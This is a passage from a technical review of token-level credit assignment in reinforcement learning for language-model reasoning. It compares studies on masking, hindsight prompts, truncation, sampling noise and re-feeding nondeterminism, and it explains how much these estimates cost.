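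### What one greedy continuation can miss

The test gives only a yes or no for each token. If a swap lowers the success probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the greedy continuation may still be correct, and in that case the token counts as irrelevant. A swap that hardly changes the success probability can also count as causal if the greedy continuation happens to reach a wrong answer.

Another problem is that the model sampled the original responses but finished the altered ones greedily. At some positions, greedy decoding might have failed even with the original token, and the test would then wrongly count the failure as an effect of the token. If the model had originally sampled its second most likely token, the swap would replace that token with itself. Finishing each response greedily from the original token as well would show whether the swap caused the failure.

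The test also starts from correct responses, so it can't identify the tokens that made a wrong response fail.

Finally, the test forces an alternative into the text however unlikely it was. The test would probably count the earlier minus sign as causal, even though its advantage is tiny, and an entropy ranking would miss it. Entropy's low recall therefore shows that it misses many essential tokens, but not whether it misses many of the tokens that matter for the policy gradient.

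### Do the better scores train better models?

The researchers also trained three models with different token weights. These are average scores on mathematics benchmarks:

| Weights | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 47.8 | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| Random | 47.8 | 51.1 | 56.8 |
| Entropy | 48.9 | 52.5 | 57.9 |
| KTAE | not tested | not tested | 59.0 |
| OAR-G | 49.2 | 53.2 | 59.2 |
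| OAR-P | 49.7 | 53.7 | 59.5 |

The three signals that appear in both tests rank in the same order here as in the recall test. KTAE, designed by Sun and colleagues, is harder to explain because it only counts which words occur in correct and wrong responses, yet it performs almost as well as a method that masks every token.

The averages for the two larger models combine single-attempt accuracy with the chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts. On single attempts alone, the gap is even smaller, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaging 57.7% with KTAE, 57.8% with OAR-G and 58.0% with OAR-P. Some of the KTAE numbers come from its original report rather than a new run. KTAE wasn't part of the recall test, so we don't know whether it finds the same tokens or helps for some other reason.

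How the method uses the scores matters at least as much as the scores themselves. With OAR-G on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers got these results by changing only the threshold:

| Rule | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no token weights | 90.5% | 75.8% |
| Threshold at 0.3 | 91.2% | 78.1% |
| Threshold at 0.7 | 89.8% | 74.2% |
| Only reduce credit | 85.2% | 70.1% |
| Only increase credit | 81.5% | 61.3% |

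The last run was unstable. The same token-scoring method can therefore leave a model 2 points above GRPO on MATH500 or 14 points below it, so accuracy after training is a weak test of whether the scores are causal.

There is a little evidence that better recall and better training go together. The researchers tried three ways of measuring the change in the answer, and the one with the highest recall also had the highest accuracy. But the three scored 78.4%, 78.0% and 77.3% on MATH500, so the highest and lowest differ by only five or six problems.

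OAR-P's update phase took 4.2 times as long per token as GRPO's, even when it processed many masked copies at once. OAR-G's took 1.4 times as long. Responses in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens.

### Telling the model how its response turned out

Many hindsight methods assume that a token's probability shifts in an informative direction when the model is given the outcome. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) tested this assumption by telling a model that a response was correct and then that the same response was incorrect.

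Probability theory makes a clear prediction here. If V is the success probability before the token, then:

π(token) = V · π(token | success) + (1 − V) · π(token | failure)

A token's ordinary probability is a weighted average of its probabilities in successes and in failures, so it must lie between them. News of success and news of failure should therefore never move a token's probability in the same direction. In the geometry problem, the model succeeds 60% of the time and writes "cosine" in 50% of successes and 25% of failures, so its overall probability of writing "cosine" is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.40. News of success should raise that probability, and news of failure should lower it. The probability of a word that doesn't affect the outcome shouldn't change in either case.

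The researchers took four responses to each of 100 mathematics problems and had the model reread each response, unchanged, with two prompts. One prompt said that a verifier had found the solution correct, and lavishly praised the reasoning. The other said that the solution was incorrect, and condemned the reasoning just as strongly.

Between 8% and 10% of the tokens shifted noticeably under both prompts, and 91–96% of these shifted in the same direction. Three milder pairs of prompts, including one pair that stated only the outcome, led to the same conclusion.

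The models' predictions therefore violate the consistency condition under which hindsight scores equal causal credit. Shen, Huang and colleagues found that a similar condition mostly held for the letter that answers a multiple-choice question, but it evidently doesn't hold for the tokens in long reasoning. A likely reason is that any commentary before a response changes the model's predictions about style more than its predictions about success.

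The biggest shifts occurred on words that usually have good substitutes, such as "The", "So", "But", "Therefore" and "Wait". Digits and equals signs hardly shifted. These lists use raw counts, so they favor common words. After the favorable prompt, for example, "The" became clearly more likely about 8,300 times but stayed almost unchanged about 66,200 times.

The digits' stability also doesn't show that they are important. As with SCAPO's drift, the model may already have been certain of them. The experiment shows that the shifts are unreliable as credit, but it can't show which tokens affected the answer because it changed only the prompt.

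### Lowering the credit of sensitive tokens

He, Wu and Wang used this finding in a method called CSCR (Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation). A token's sensitivity is the size of its larger shift under the two prompts. Tokens with a sensitivity below 0.05 keep a weight of 1. As sensitivity rises above that, the weight falls gradually toward 0.8, and is 0.87 at a sensitivity of 0.15. CSCR rescales the weights so that the total credit stays the same, and the reward determines the credit's sign.

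CSCR averaged 53.7% accuracy over five sets of competition problems with Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 49.0% for GRPO. With Qwen3-4B, the averages were 73.3% and 71.2%. These gains are large for a method that reduces the credit of fewer than one token in five, and never by more than a fifth before rescaling. With the smaller model, CSCR's responses also grew to about 11,500 tokens, while GRPO's stayed between 9,500 and 10,000, so longer reasoning may explain some of the difference in accuracy. Shuffling the same weights among the tokens of each response would show whether it matters which tokens lose credit.

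Using the direction of the shifts in training did serious harm. In another experiment, the researchers showed the model the correct answer and replaced the sign of GRPO's advantage with the sign of each large shift. This reversed the credit for only 1.5–5% of tokens, but every run collapsed within about 30 updates. The models repeated words such as "the" and "but" until they reached the length limit. These words tend to become more likely regardless of the feedback, so the method kept reinforcing them.

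He, Wu and Wang explain CSCR's success by saying that sensitive tokens contribute more noise than useful credit, so lowering their weight helps. Their own results make this explanation less certain:

| Change to sensitive tokens | Result on Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|
| Lower the weight by up to 20% | Best and most stable training |
| Raise the weight by up to 20% | Better than GRPO |
| Lower the weight by up to 50% or 100% | Collapse |
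| Raise the weight by up to 50% or 100% | Little improvement, much higher entropy |

These tokens seem to be necessary for coherent writing, even if their credit is noisy. Moderately increasing their weight helped and ignoring them was disastrous, neither of which should have happened if they were only a source of noise.

This also reduces the conflict with other methods. Wang and colleagues trained only on the most uncertain tokens, which include many of the same connecting words, and HP-RLVR gives more credit to tokens that hindsight makes more or less likely. CSCR makes a small change in the opposite direction. Sensitivity and entropy are different measures, and the training setups also differ, so these results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that a gain from reweighting is weak evidence of what the favored tokens do.

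Hindsight may also be more useful on some tasks than others. In these experiments SDPO, the method that CREDIT adjusts, averaged 47.8% with Qwen3-1.7B, almost the same as the untrained model's 47.7%. On the science questions that Shen, Huang and colleagues used, SDPO easily beat GRPO.

### Deleting confident text

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, treat high confidence as a sign that a token is valuable. They score each token the model wrote by taking its log-probability, subtracting the average for the response and dividing by the standard deviation. They expect high-scoring tokens to contain the core of the reasoning and low-scoring ones to be exploration or filler.

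They tested this on Qwen3-4B by removing a fifth of the reasoning, choosing either high-scoring, random or low-scoring stretches. They also removed the final answer and had the model write a new one. In a second version, they left the text in place but stopped later tokens from attending to the selected stretches. The table shows how much correctness fell:

| Test | High-scoring text | Random text | Low-scoring text |
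|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, deletion | 2.6% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| MATH, blocked attention | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| OlympiadBench, deletion | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| OlympiadBench, blocked attention | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The order is the same in all four tests, and blocking attention avoids the abrupt gaps that deletion leaves in the text. So the score is some evidence of which parts the model uses for its answer. But the effects are small even when the model goes without a fifth of its reasoning, probably because other parts contain the same information.

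A high score could also identify text that restates a result instead of producing it. Models assign higher probability to text that repeats what they have already written. If the reasoning ends with "so the total is 28", deleting that line may damage the answer more than deleting the step that calculated the total. Removing only the final answer wouldn't rule this out.

Both interventions keep the later text, so they measure direct rather than total effects. Zeng and colleagues encountered this difference when they tried to train models on shortened responses. Useful corrections often had low scores, so the shortening removed them along with the filler. The later steps no longer followed from the earlier ones, and training on the shortened responses failed. A correction can score low even if the model needed it to reach the right result, because the later text already contains that result.

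The score's relationship with correctness also depends on the model. It reversed in those failed runs, since a model stuck repeating an error can assign very high probability to the next word. Anyone who uses the score on a new model would have to test it again.

Zeng and colleagues used the score in reinforcement learning to shorten responses. Qwen3-8B's average response length fell from 6,252 to 1,476 tokens, while accuracy went from 61.9% to 62.7%. But these results don't isolate the effect of token credit, because the method also penalized excessive length and the test's 8,192-token limit probably lowered the original model's accuracy.

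### When a turning point is only a budget limit

Interventions can mislead us too. Suppose a model always solves a problem in exactly 3,000 tokens, so its true success probability is 1 at every point. If we cut its response at different places and allow each continuation only 1,000 tokens, the measured success rate will be 0 before token 2,000 and 1 from there on. The text around token 2,000 will look like a breakthrough only because the rest of the solution now fits within the limit.

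Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, controlled for this by comparing continuations with fresh attempts. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, worked on 89 MATH problems each, for a total of 178 cases. Bulut cut each response at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens, then sampled four continuations with 1,024 tokens for reasoning. The models also attempted the same problems from scratch with various token budgets, so that a 1,024-token prefix and its continuation, for example, could be compared with a fresh attempt of 2,048 tokens.

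A case counted as "prefix-limited" if it met three conditions:

- The continuations succeeded at least 75% of the time, and still did at the next cut.
- They succeeded at least 50 percentage points more often than fresh attempts with the same total number of tokens.
- Fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens still succeeded less than 75% of the time.

Only 1 of the 178 cases did so, but a later breakthrough could have qualified in only 51 of them. In 84 cases the model never reached the 75% threshold, and in 43 it did so within the first 16 tokens.

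Prefixes may still have been useful in the other 177. Continuing from a long prefix beat starting again in all nine cases where Bulut could match the budgets exactly, by a median of 31 percentage points. When four more cases without an exact match are included, fresh attempts with the largest budget reached the 75% threshold in 11 of 13. The existing reasoning mostly saved tokens, and seldom led to a solution that the model couldn't have found by starting again.

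If a credit estimate allows every continuation the same number of new tokens, it will credit text merely for coming later in the solution. Applying one token limit to the whole response, including the prefix, avoids this.

The 1 in 178 figure doesn't measure how often tokens have large advantages. A token's advantage compares it with the model's other choices at the same prefix, while Bulut compared the whole prefix with starting over. "Cosine" can raise the success probability by 15 points even if a fresh attempt has a good chance of choosing "cosine" again.

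### When a signal only recognizes the problem

The same paper examines claims that a model's internal activations reveal early whether a response will succeed. Researchers usually test such signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect signal gives 1.

A signal can do well on this test by recognizing easy problems. If λ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same problem, then:

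AUROC = λ · (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) · (AUROC between problems)

With one response per problem, λ is zero, so the test contains no information about what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one.

Bulut recreated one of the published results with responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to 128 MATH problems. Using the model's activations after four tokens, a classifier predicted whether a response would succeed with an AUROC of 0.849. But on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its AUROC within problems was 0.496, no better than guessing. On a set of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 responses, scoring each response by the success rate of other attempts at the same problem gave an AUROC of 0.873 without using the response itself.

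A classifier that Bulut trained on differences within problems did slightly better, scoring 0.556 after 32 tokens, but most of the signal came from three problems. So the early tokens carry some information about the attempt, but it is weak in this data.

The result applies to value networks and other learned predictors of success. A predictor's high score across many problems is poor evidence that it can assign credit within a response. Comparing responses to the same problem removes this error, though differences between their prefixes can still cause the confounding we saw with "clearly".

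The score from Zeng and colleagues passes a version of this check. They compared responses to the same problem, controlling for length, average confidence and repetition, and found that those with a larger share of tokens with above-average scores were more often correct. This is an association between whole responses and correctness, so it is not evidence about any particular token.

### Detecting an error is easier than predicting its repair

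A signal that correctly identifies a bad attempt may still not predict whether more reasoning would improve it. Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*. They stopped a model every 256 tokens, made it answer immediately, and compared that answer with its answers after each of four 256-token continuations from the same prefix.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on grade-school and competition mathematics, with 218,280 stopping points. On the problems held back for testing, one continuation had these effects:

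| Model | Wrong answer became correct | Correct answer became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.6% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 18.9% | 1.9% |

Chu and colleagues then looked for signals that take little compute and predict these changes. The best single predictor of a repair was persistence, meaning how often the model's recent answers agreed with its current one. Its AUROC was 0.66 for Qwen3 and 0.67 for DeepSeek. A combination of signals reached about 0.77. The combination scored 0.88 for Qwen3 and 0.84 for DeepSeek at recognizing that the current answer was wrong.

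Chu and colleagues also used the signals to decide which problems should get more computation. A simple rule that favored answers likely to be wrong raised accuracy, averaged over different budgets, by 1.8% for Qwen3 and 1.6% for DeepSeek compared with treating all problems equally. Adding separate predictions of repair and damage changed this by −0.7% and +0.1%, neither clearly different from zero. Directly predicting the value of continuing added 0.7% for DeepSeek but gave no reliable gain for Qwen3. On a third model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, both additions did slightly worse than the simple rule, though they didn't refit the predictors for it.

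In contrast, the results of three continuations predicted whether a fourth would repair or damage the answer with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.95. The prefix therefore contains much more information about the value of continuing than the low-compute signals capture. Using the three results to allocate computation improved performance by 5.4% for DeepSeek, but the 1.4% gain for Qwen3 could be due to chance. These figures exclude the computation needed to obtain the three results.

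Part of the problem may be that the allocation rules look only one step ahead. Even so, the study shows why a judge that finds errors shouldn't automatically be used to assign credit. On InT's hardest problems, an extreme case, removing a clearly wrong step and trying again hardly changed the success rate.

### Which effect did each study measure?

Some results appear to disagree only because the researchers changed different things. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) uses another definition of a token's effect, the change in a model's benchmark accuracy when the token is banned at every step of generation. Banning "wait" everywhere tests whether the model can manage without the word, but a single "wait" might still turn a particular response from wrong to right.

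| Study | What changed | Compared with | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAR-P's masking score | One token | Padding | Kept |
| OAR's test of its scores | One token | The second most likely token | Rewritten greedily |
| Zeng and colleagues | A fifth of the reasoning | The same text without it | Kept |
| Bulut | The whole prefix | A fresh start with equal tokens | Sampled |
| Chu and colleagues | 256 more tokens of reasoning | Answering now | Sampled |
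| *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* | Every use of a token | Whatever the model writes instead | Rewritten |

CSCR isn't in the table because it changes the prompt and measures the effect on the tokens, which is the reverse of credit assignment.

In both the OAR and Zeng studies, uncertainty was a poor guide to the text an answer depends on. Entropy identified fewer causal tokens than masking did, and deleting improbable text did less damage than deleting random text. This seems to conflict with the success of training on uncertain tokens. He et al., in their work on hindsight credit, also cite Token Hidden Reward, a method that learns a reward for each token. The tokens carrying that reward overlapped with high-entropy positions by over 90%.

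Both findings can be true. In CreditFilter's terms, swapping or deleting a token measures the effect of a different choice, while the policy gradient also depends on how likely the model is to make that choice.

The disagreement over connecting words is harder to explain this way. Some methods give these words more credit and CSCR gives them less, and the papers report gains over GRPO in both cases. We would need to know the advantages of those words to tell which is right, but none of these studies compared a token-level signal with advantages estimated from repeated continuations before and after the same token.

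## Why are interventional estimates costly and noisy during training?

Repeated continuations could settle many disagreements about which tokens matter, but they take a great deal of computation. Suppose a response is 10,000 tokens long and we sample eight continuations from every position. A continuation has 5,000 tokens left to write on average, so the total is:

10,000 positions × 8 continuations × 5,000 tokens = 400 million tokens

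The measurement requires generating 40,000 times as many tokens as the response contains. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the top speed of a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 graphics processor at about 5,000 tokens per second. At that speed, the response takes two seconds to generate and the measurement takes 22 hours.

With 20 evenly spaced cut points, the total falls to 800,000 tokens, or 80 times the length of the response. That is enough to generate ten more GRPO groups of eight responses. In general, sampling K continuations from each of m cut points takes about m·K/2 times as many tokens as the response contains. If a response ten times as long also has ten times as many cut points, measuring it takes a hundred times as many tokens.

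One set of continuations per cut point is enough to estimate the advantage of the text between two cuts. To compare a single token with a chosen reference token, we need a second set of continuations that start from the same prefix followed by the reference token. For 20 tokens, this doubles the compute to 160 times what it takes to generate the response.

The extra time is less than you would expect from these totals, because the software runs many continuations at once and can reuse its work on a shared prefix. VinePPO's training steps took about two to five times as long as PPO's, on responses of at most 1,024 tokens. PPO needs extra memory for its value network, which takes up 112 gigabytes during training for a 7-billion-parameter model.

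### The sampling error

Each continuation either succeeds or fails, so a success probability p estimated from K continuations has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K). With p = 0.5 and K = 8, this is 0.18. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.25, which is larger than the advantage of "cosine" in the geometry problem.

To measure an effect of 0.05 at two standard errors, we need a standard error of 0.025 for the difference. This takes K = 2 × 0.25/0.025², or 800 continuations per arm. The number grows with the inverse square of the effect:

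| True effect | Continuations per arm | Tokens for both arms, at 5,000 per continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32 | 320,000 |
| 0.05 | 800 | 8 million |
| 0.0034 | 173,000 | 1.7 billion |

The last row is the root-mean-square advantage in the earlier 20,000-token response, so measuring the effect of a typical token this way is infeasible. The error is smaller when the outcome is nearly certain. At a success probability of 0.95, measuring an effect of 0.05 takes about 150 continuations per arm.

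Even reference measurements are imprecise. Kazemnejad and colleagues treated the average of 256 continuations as the true value of a step. At a success probability of 0.5, that average has a standard error of 0.031, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.044.

Large effects are easier to detect. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of whole messages in teams of cooperating language models. Its method, C3, replaces one message with alternatives and lets the rest of the team continue. With four continuations per alternative, C3's ranking of the alternatives correlated at 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 continuations. The correlation between two separate 16-continuation rankings was only slightly higher, at 0.73. However, a message contains many tokens and can change the outcome much more than a single token usually does.

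### Choosing the largest estimates selects noise

Noise does the most harm when a method measures many tokens and keeps those with the largest estimates. If 10,000 tokens have no effect on the answer, and each is measured with eight continuations per arm at a success probability of 0.5, about 770 will appear by chance to change the success probability by at least 0.5, and about five by at least 0.875.

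If we add 20 tokens that actually raise the success probability from 0.25 to 0.75, about 13 of them will pass the threshold of 0.5, so about 98% of the selected tokens will be noise.

With 32 continuations per arm, about one of the 10,000 irrelevant tokens and about 11 of the 20 relevant ones pass the same threshold. It takes less compute to estimate every token's effect roughly and then retest only the selected tokens with fresh continuations. The first estimates can't be reused for the retest because selecting tokens with high estimates makes those estimates too high on average.

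*Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* banned each of 200 tokens in turn and tested whether accuracy changed, using a 5% significance level. Chance alone should produce about ten significant results per benchmark. The paper found seven on MATH problems and three on an instruction-following test, with no token in common, and none of the ten remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

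All ten bans lowered accuracy, and the paper takes this as evidence that some of the tokens matter, since ten coin flips would all land the same way only about once in 500 tries. But the results are not independent, because each benchmark had a single baseline. An unusually good baseline run would make every ban on that benchmark look harmful.

### Feeding text back in does not repeat the computation

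Re-running a model from a prefix adds another source of noise. Methods such as VinePPO assume that feeding the text back in returns the model to the state it was in when it generated that text. However, the model's internal values do not exactly match the original ones, even though the text is identical.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If we add the two small numbers first, we get 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

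The order depends on how the software processes the text. While a model writes, it handles one token at a time and stores intermediate results in the KV cache for later use. When we feed a prefix back in, the software processes many tokens together, which groups the sums differently (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Detent*).

Other users' requests can also affect an answer, because the software processes requests in batches and picks its calculation routines, called kernels, partly by batch size. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), argue that changing batch sizes are the main reason the same request can get different answers. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a standard system, its answers changed on 33 of 1,319 grade-school problems.

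The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. One different token can then change the rest of the text.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how much this affects estimates of token credit. The experiment used GSM8K and went as follows:

1. Sample eight responses to each problem, and pick tokens where the model's top choice was less than 2.7 times as likely as its second choice.
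2. At each of these tokens, sample K continuations after the original token and K after the best alternative. The difference in success rates is the credit estimate.
3. In the first pass, start the continuations from the results stored while the model was writing.
4. In the second pass, send exactly the same requests again. Any disagreement with the first pass gives the replica floor, the rate at which two nominally identical measurements disagree.
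5. In the third pass, clear the stored results and feed the text back in.

All three passes used the same random seeds, so only rounding differences could make them disagree. Two passes disagreed on a token if the credit they gave it differed in sign, with zero counted as a sign of its own. Matteson left out tokens that got zero credit in all three passes.

To imitate methods that look for critical tokens, Matteson also selected the tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in either direction. The overlap in the table is the number of tokens selected in both passes divided by the number selected in at least one.

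| Model and setting | Disagreement after re-feeding | Replica floor | Overlap after re-feeding | Overlap between identical passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 4 | 33.8% | 15.1% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 8 | 35.7% | 10.4% | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 16 | 36.8% | 23.0% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one greedy continuation | 40.2% | 13.8% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| A 7B model trained with GRPO, K = 4 | 35.4% | 9.1% | 0.66 | 0.88 |
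| Phi-4-mini, K = 4 | 48.6% | 20.8% | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, batch-invariant kernels, K = 4 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On standard software, an exact repeat of the measurement changed the result 9–23% of the time. Re-feeding the text raised disagreement 14 to 28 percentage points above that floor.

Part of the excess comes from how Matteson counted disagreements. In the main setting, 77 tokens had nonzero credit only after re-feeding, and 18 had it only in the second pass. Each counted as a disagreement. When Matteson counted only tokens with nonzero credit in the first pass, the excess was 7 to 21 points.

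Most differences between passes were small. With four continuations per arm, estimates move in steps of 0.25, and many moved between zero and a nearby value. Credit switched between positive and negative for at most 6.2% of tokens after re-feeding and 5.9% between identical passes. These small shifts also changed which tokens were selected. Whenever a token was selected in only one of the two passes, at least one of its two estimates was within one step of the threshold.

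### Why averages survive

Re-feeding changed the average credit estimate by only −0.011 (95% confidence interval −0.029 to +0.006). There is no reason to expect rounding to favor correct answers over wrong ones, so its effects largely cancel when training averages over many tokens. Methods like VinePPO, which use every estimate, are therefore much less vulnerable to rounding errors than methods that select a few critical tokens. The result is also consistent with the claim by Chen, Sun and colleagues that re-running from text gives unbiased credit, because that claim is about the average over continuations.

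The results differ between passes because the order in which kernels add numbers can depend on what else is in the batch. Batch-invariant kernels keep that order the same, and with them all three passes gave identical results on all 395 tokens tested, 106 of which had nonzero credit (last row of the table).

Fixing both the seeds and the kernels produces the same critical tokens every time, but many of them may still be wrong. With four continuations per arm and a success probability of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is still 0.35. If we measured a token with no effect twice, using different seeds, the two results would disagree about 71% of the time, counting roughly as Matteson does. Rounding brings back part of the sampling noise that shared seeds hide.

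The experiment was small. It cost under $10 and covered one benchmark, one software version, one type of processor and models of up to about 7 billion parameters. It looked only at tokens where the model's top two choices were close, which is where rounding should matter most. It didn't include a second re-feeding pass, so we don't know how often two re-fed measurements agree. That number would be useful because most credit methods re-feed the text for both arms. The paper recommends two remedies, first batch-invariant kernels and then saving the model's internal state, and Matteson develops a tool for the second.

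Those kernels can be slow. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that had to be repeatable to ten ordinary ones forced all eleven to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. Xin and colleagues found that the repeatable modes of two popular systems took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes. Their system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long because it keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from influencing which ones run. With fixed seeds, it reproduced responses exactly even when the software divided the text differently between reading and writing.

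Resuming from the stored results avoids most of the slowdown, but it uses memory and doesn't remove the replica floor. Some systems keep the KV cache between requests, so they already do this without their users noticing. Zhang recommends that studies state which kind of replay they used and report a replica floor, which takes only one extra batch of requests to measure.

### Alternatives the model would almost never write

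An interventional estimate also requires a sensible reference token, because the effect of forcing an arbitrary token may have little bearing on training. In the expected update, each token's advantage is weighted by its probability, so a token that the model writes once in 10,000 times can have a huge effect when we force it and still contribute almost nothing to the update.

A very likely token, by contrast, can only have a small advantage. Li (2026) proves in *The Variance of Thought* that the size of a token's advantage can't exceed one minus its probability. If the model writes a token 99% of the time, as with the earlier minus sign, its advantage is at most 0.01, no matter how large an effect we measure when we force a different token.

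An artificial reference can also introduce a bias that sampling more continuations doesn't remove. Chen, Sun and colleagues analyze methods that measure a message's value by replacing it with an empty one. The empty message changes what the other agents read, which adds the same amount to the credit of every alternative at that point. This preserves the ranking within a point but can distort comparisons between points. Suppose two messages at different points have true values of +0.10 and +0.20, and the empty messages add 0.30 to the first and 0.05 to the second. The estimates are then +0.40 and +0.25, which wrongly ranks the first message higher.

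C3 avoids this by sampling the alternatives from the model itself. Matteson's restriction to close choices has a similar effect because the alternative is always at least 37% as likely as the model's top choice. However, sampled alternatives rarely include good but unusual ideas, such as the extra line in the triangle.

### Estimates depend on the settings and go out of date

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the more likely tokens. At temperature 1, the model samples from its ordinary probabilities, and at temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token. In the geometry problem, "cosine" has an advantage of +0.15 at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the model always writes "cosine", so its advantage is zero, even if the success rate after each word stays the same. Continuations should therefore use the same temperature as the training responses.

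A length limit shorter than the one used in training cuts off slow but correct continuations, which then count as failures, so careful approaches get too little credit. A limit on new tokens can also create false turning points, as Bulut's experiment showed.

Training then changes the quantities we have just measured. Suppose several updates raise the probability of "cosine" from 0.40 to 0.90 and lower "sine" and the remaining words to 0.05 each. Even if the success rate after each word is unchanged, the advantages are different:

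| Next word | Success after it | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cosine" | 0.75 | +0.15 | +0.025 |
| "sine" | 0.70 | +0.10 | −0.025 |
| anything else | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.425 |

A stored estimate for "sine" would now have the wrong sign. The success rates also change as the model gets better at completing the solutions it starts.

In the experiments in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026), training returned to the same problem only about once every 100 steps, so a measurement from the previous visit would be about 100 updates out of date. Measuring again each time solves this but requires repeating the full computation at every update.

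Another remedy is to pool results across problems. Beliaev gives the model the first part of a reference solution and adjusts that part's length during training. One attempt at one problem is too noisy to guide the adjustment, so Beliaev uses the average success rate over thousands of recent responses. The average tracks the model's progress well enough, but it can't correct a mistaken estimate of one problem's difficulty.

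### When every continuation fails

If no continuation succeeds, every estimated success probability is zero, and so are the differences between them. When the true success probability is 0.01, eight continuations all fail 92% of the time.

Li works out the cost for a simple chain of choices, where one wrong choice ruins the answer. Let p be the probability of the right choice now, and P the probability of getting all the later ones right. The advantage of the right choice is (1 − p)·P, because choosing correctly raises the success probability from p·P to P. The result of a single continuation has a standard deviation of √(P(1 − P)). If P is small, the number of continuations needed to make the standard error as small as the advantage is about:

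n = 1/((1 − p)² · P)

If the model makes each choice correctly 70% of the time and ten choices remain after this one, n is about 390. With twenty remaining, it is about 14,000. The value of n grows exponentially with the number of remaining decisions, and branching at the right place doesn't help, because every branch still has to complete the rest of the chain.

This is one reason why credit is hardest to measure in the long, difficult responses that most need better credit assignment. Beliaev's approach starts attempts closer to the answer. It adjusts the length of the reference text so that about half of the attempts succeed, the rate at which rewards vary most, and removes the text entirely by the end of training.

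Giving the model more of a reference solution is useful only up to a point. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, also have the model continue from part of a reference solution, and use the full solution if the attempt fails. They want the resulting text to resemble the correct solutions the model would write by itself. They prove that the best starting point approximately maximizes d · S, where d is the probability of finishing correctly in a way that differs from the reference, and S is how unlikely the rest of the reference is under the model, measured as a negative log-probability.

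Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Help given | d | S | d · S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 0.05 | 150 | 7.5 |
| About half | 0.30 | 80 | 24 |
| Nearly everything | 0.90 | 10 | 9 |

The model usually fails when it is given little of the solution, and it has little left to write when it is given nearly all of it. Finding the best starting point for each problem would require many continuations, and that point would change as the model learned. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues instead learn one set of preferences for all problems, using continuations they generate anyway.

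Both methods need a reference solution. They also solve only part of the credit problem, because the continuations show how to finish from a good start, but the model's own prefixes may never contain one.

### Cheaper estimates

Choosing cut points carefully saves the most computation. Li's bound allows a first check using only the next-token probabilities. Wang, Yu and colleagues found that about half of a model's tokens had an entropy below 0.01. At such a position, the most likely token has an advantage of at most about 0.0013, so we can skip it unless the model wrote an unlikely token there. At the remaining positions, the check can't distinguish important choices from harmless ones, such as "So" or "Thus", so those positions still need continuations.

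Badly chosen cut points increase the number of samples needed, as the guarantees for reset methods showed. Samanta and colleagues also construct an example in which random restarts cannot avoid this increase, because as the share of improvable prefixes falls, the average effect shrinks but the noise does not.

*ForkGRPO* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these savings in a method for diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions. The method divides the early part of a response into windows and cuts at the most uncertain position in each, preferably at the end of a sentence or line. It avoids late cuts because continuations from them more often all get the same reward. The drawbacks are that tokens between cuts share credit and that the method only roughly estimates the credit for late mistakes.

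A faster version first samples a few continuations and adds more only if their rewards differ. This reduced generation compute by a factor of 1.76 while accuracy stayed about the same. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that it introduces a slight bias, but the bias could be considerable if the first sample is small. For example, if we start with two continuations and go up to eight only when their rewards differ, the first two will usually both fail when the true success probability is 0.10. We then stop with an estimate of zero, which brings the average estimate down to about 0.05.

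They also shrink estimates that could easily be noise. If Δ is the estimated change in success probability and u is an upper limit on its error variance, the credit is:

Δ · Δ²/(Δ² + u)

With eight continuations at each cut, u is 0.0625. An estimate of 0.75 shrinks only to 0.675, but 0.25 shrinks to 0.125 and 0.125 shrinks to 0.025. The shrinkage limits how much weak evidence affects training, but it also removes most of the credit from tokens with small real effects.

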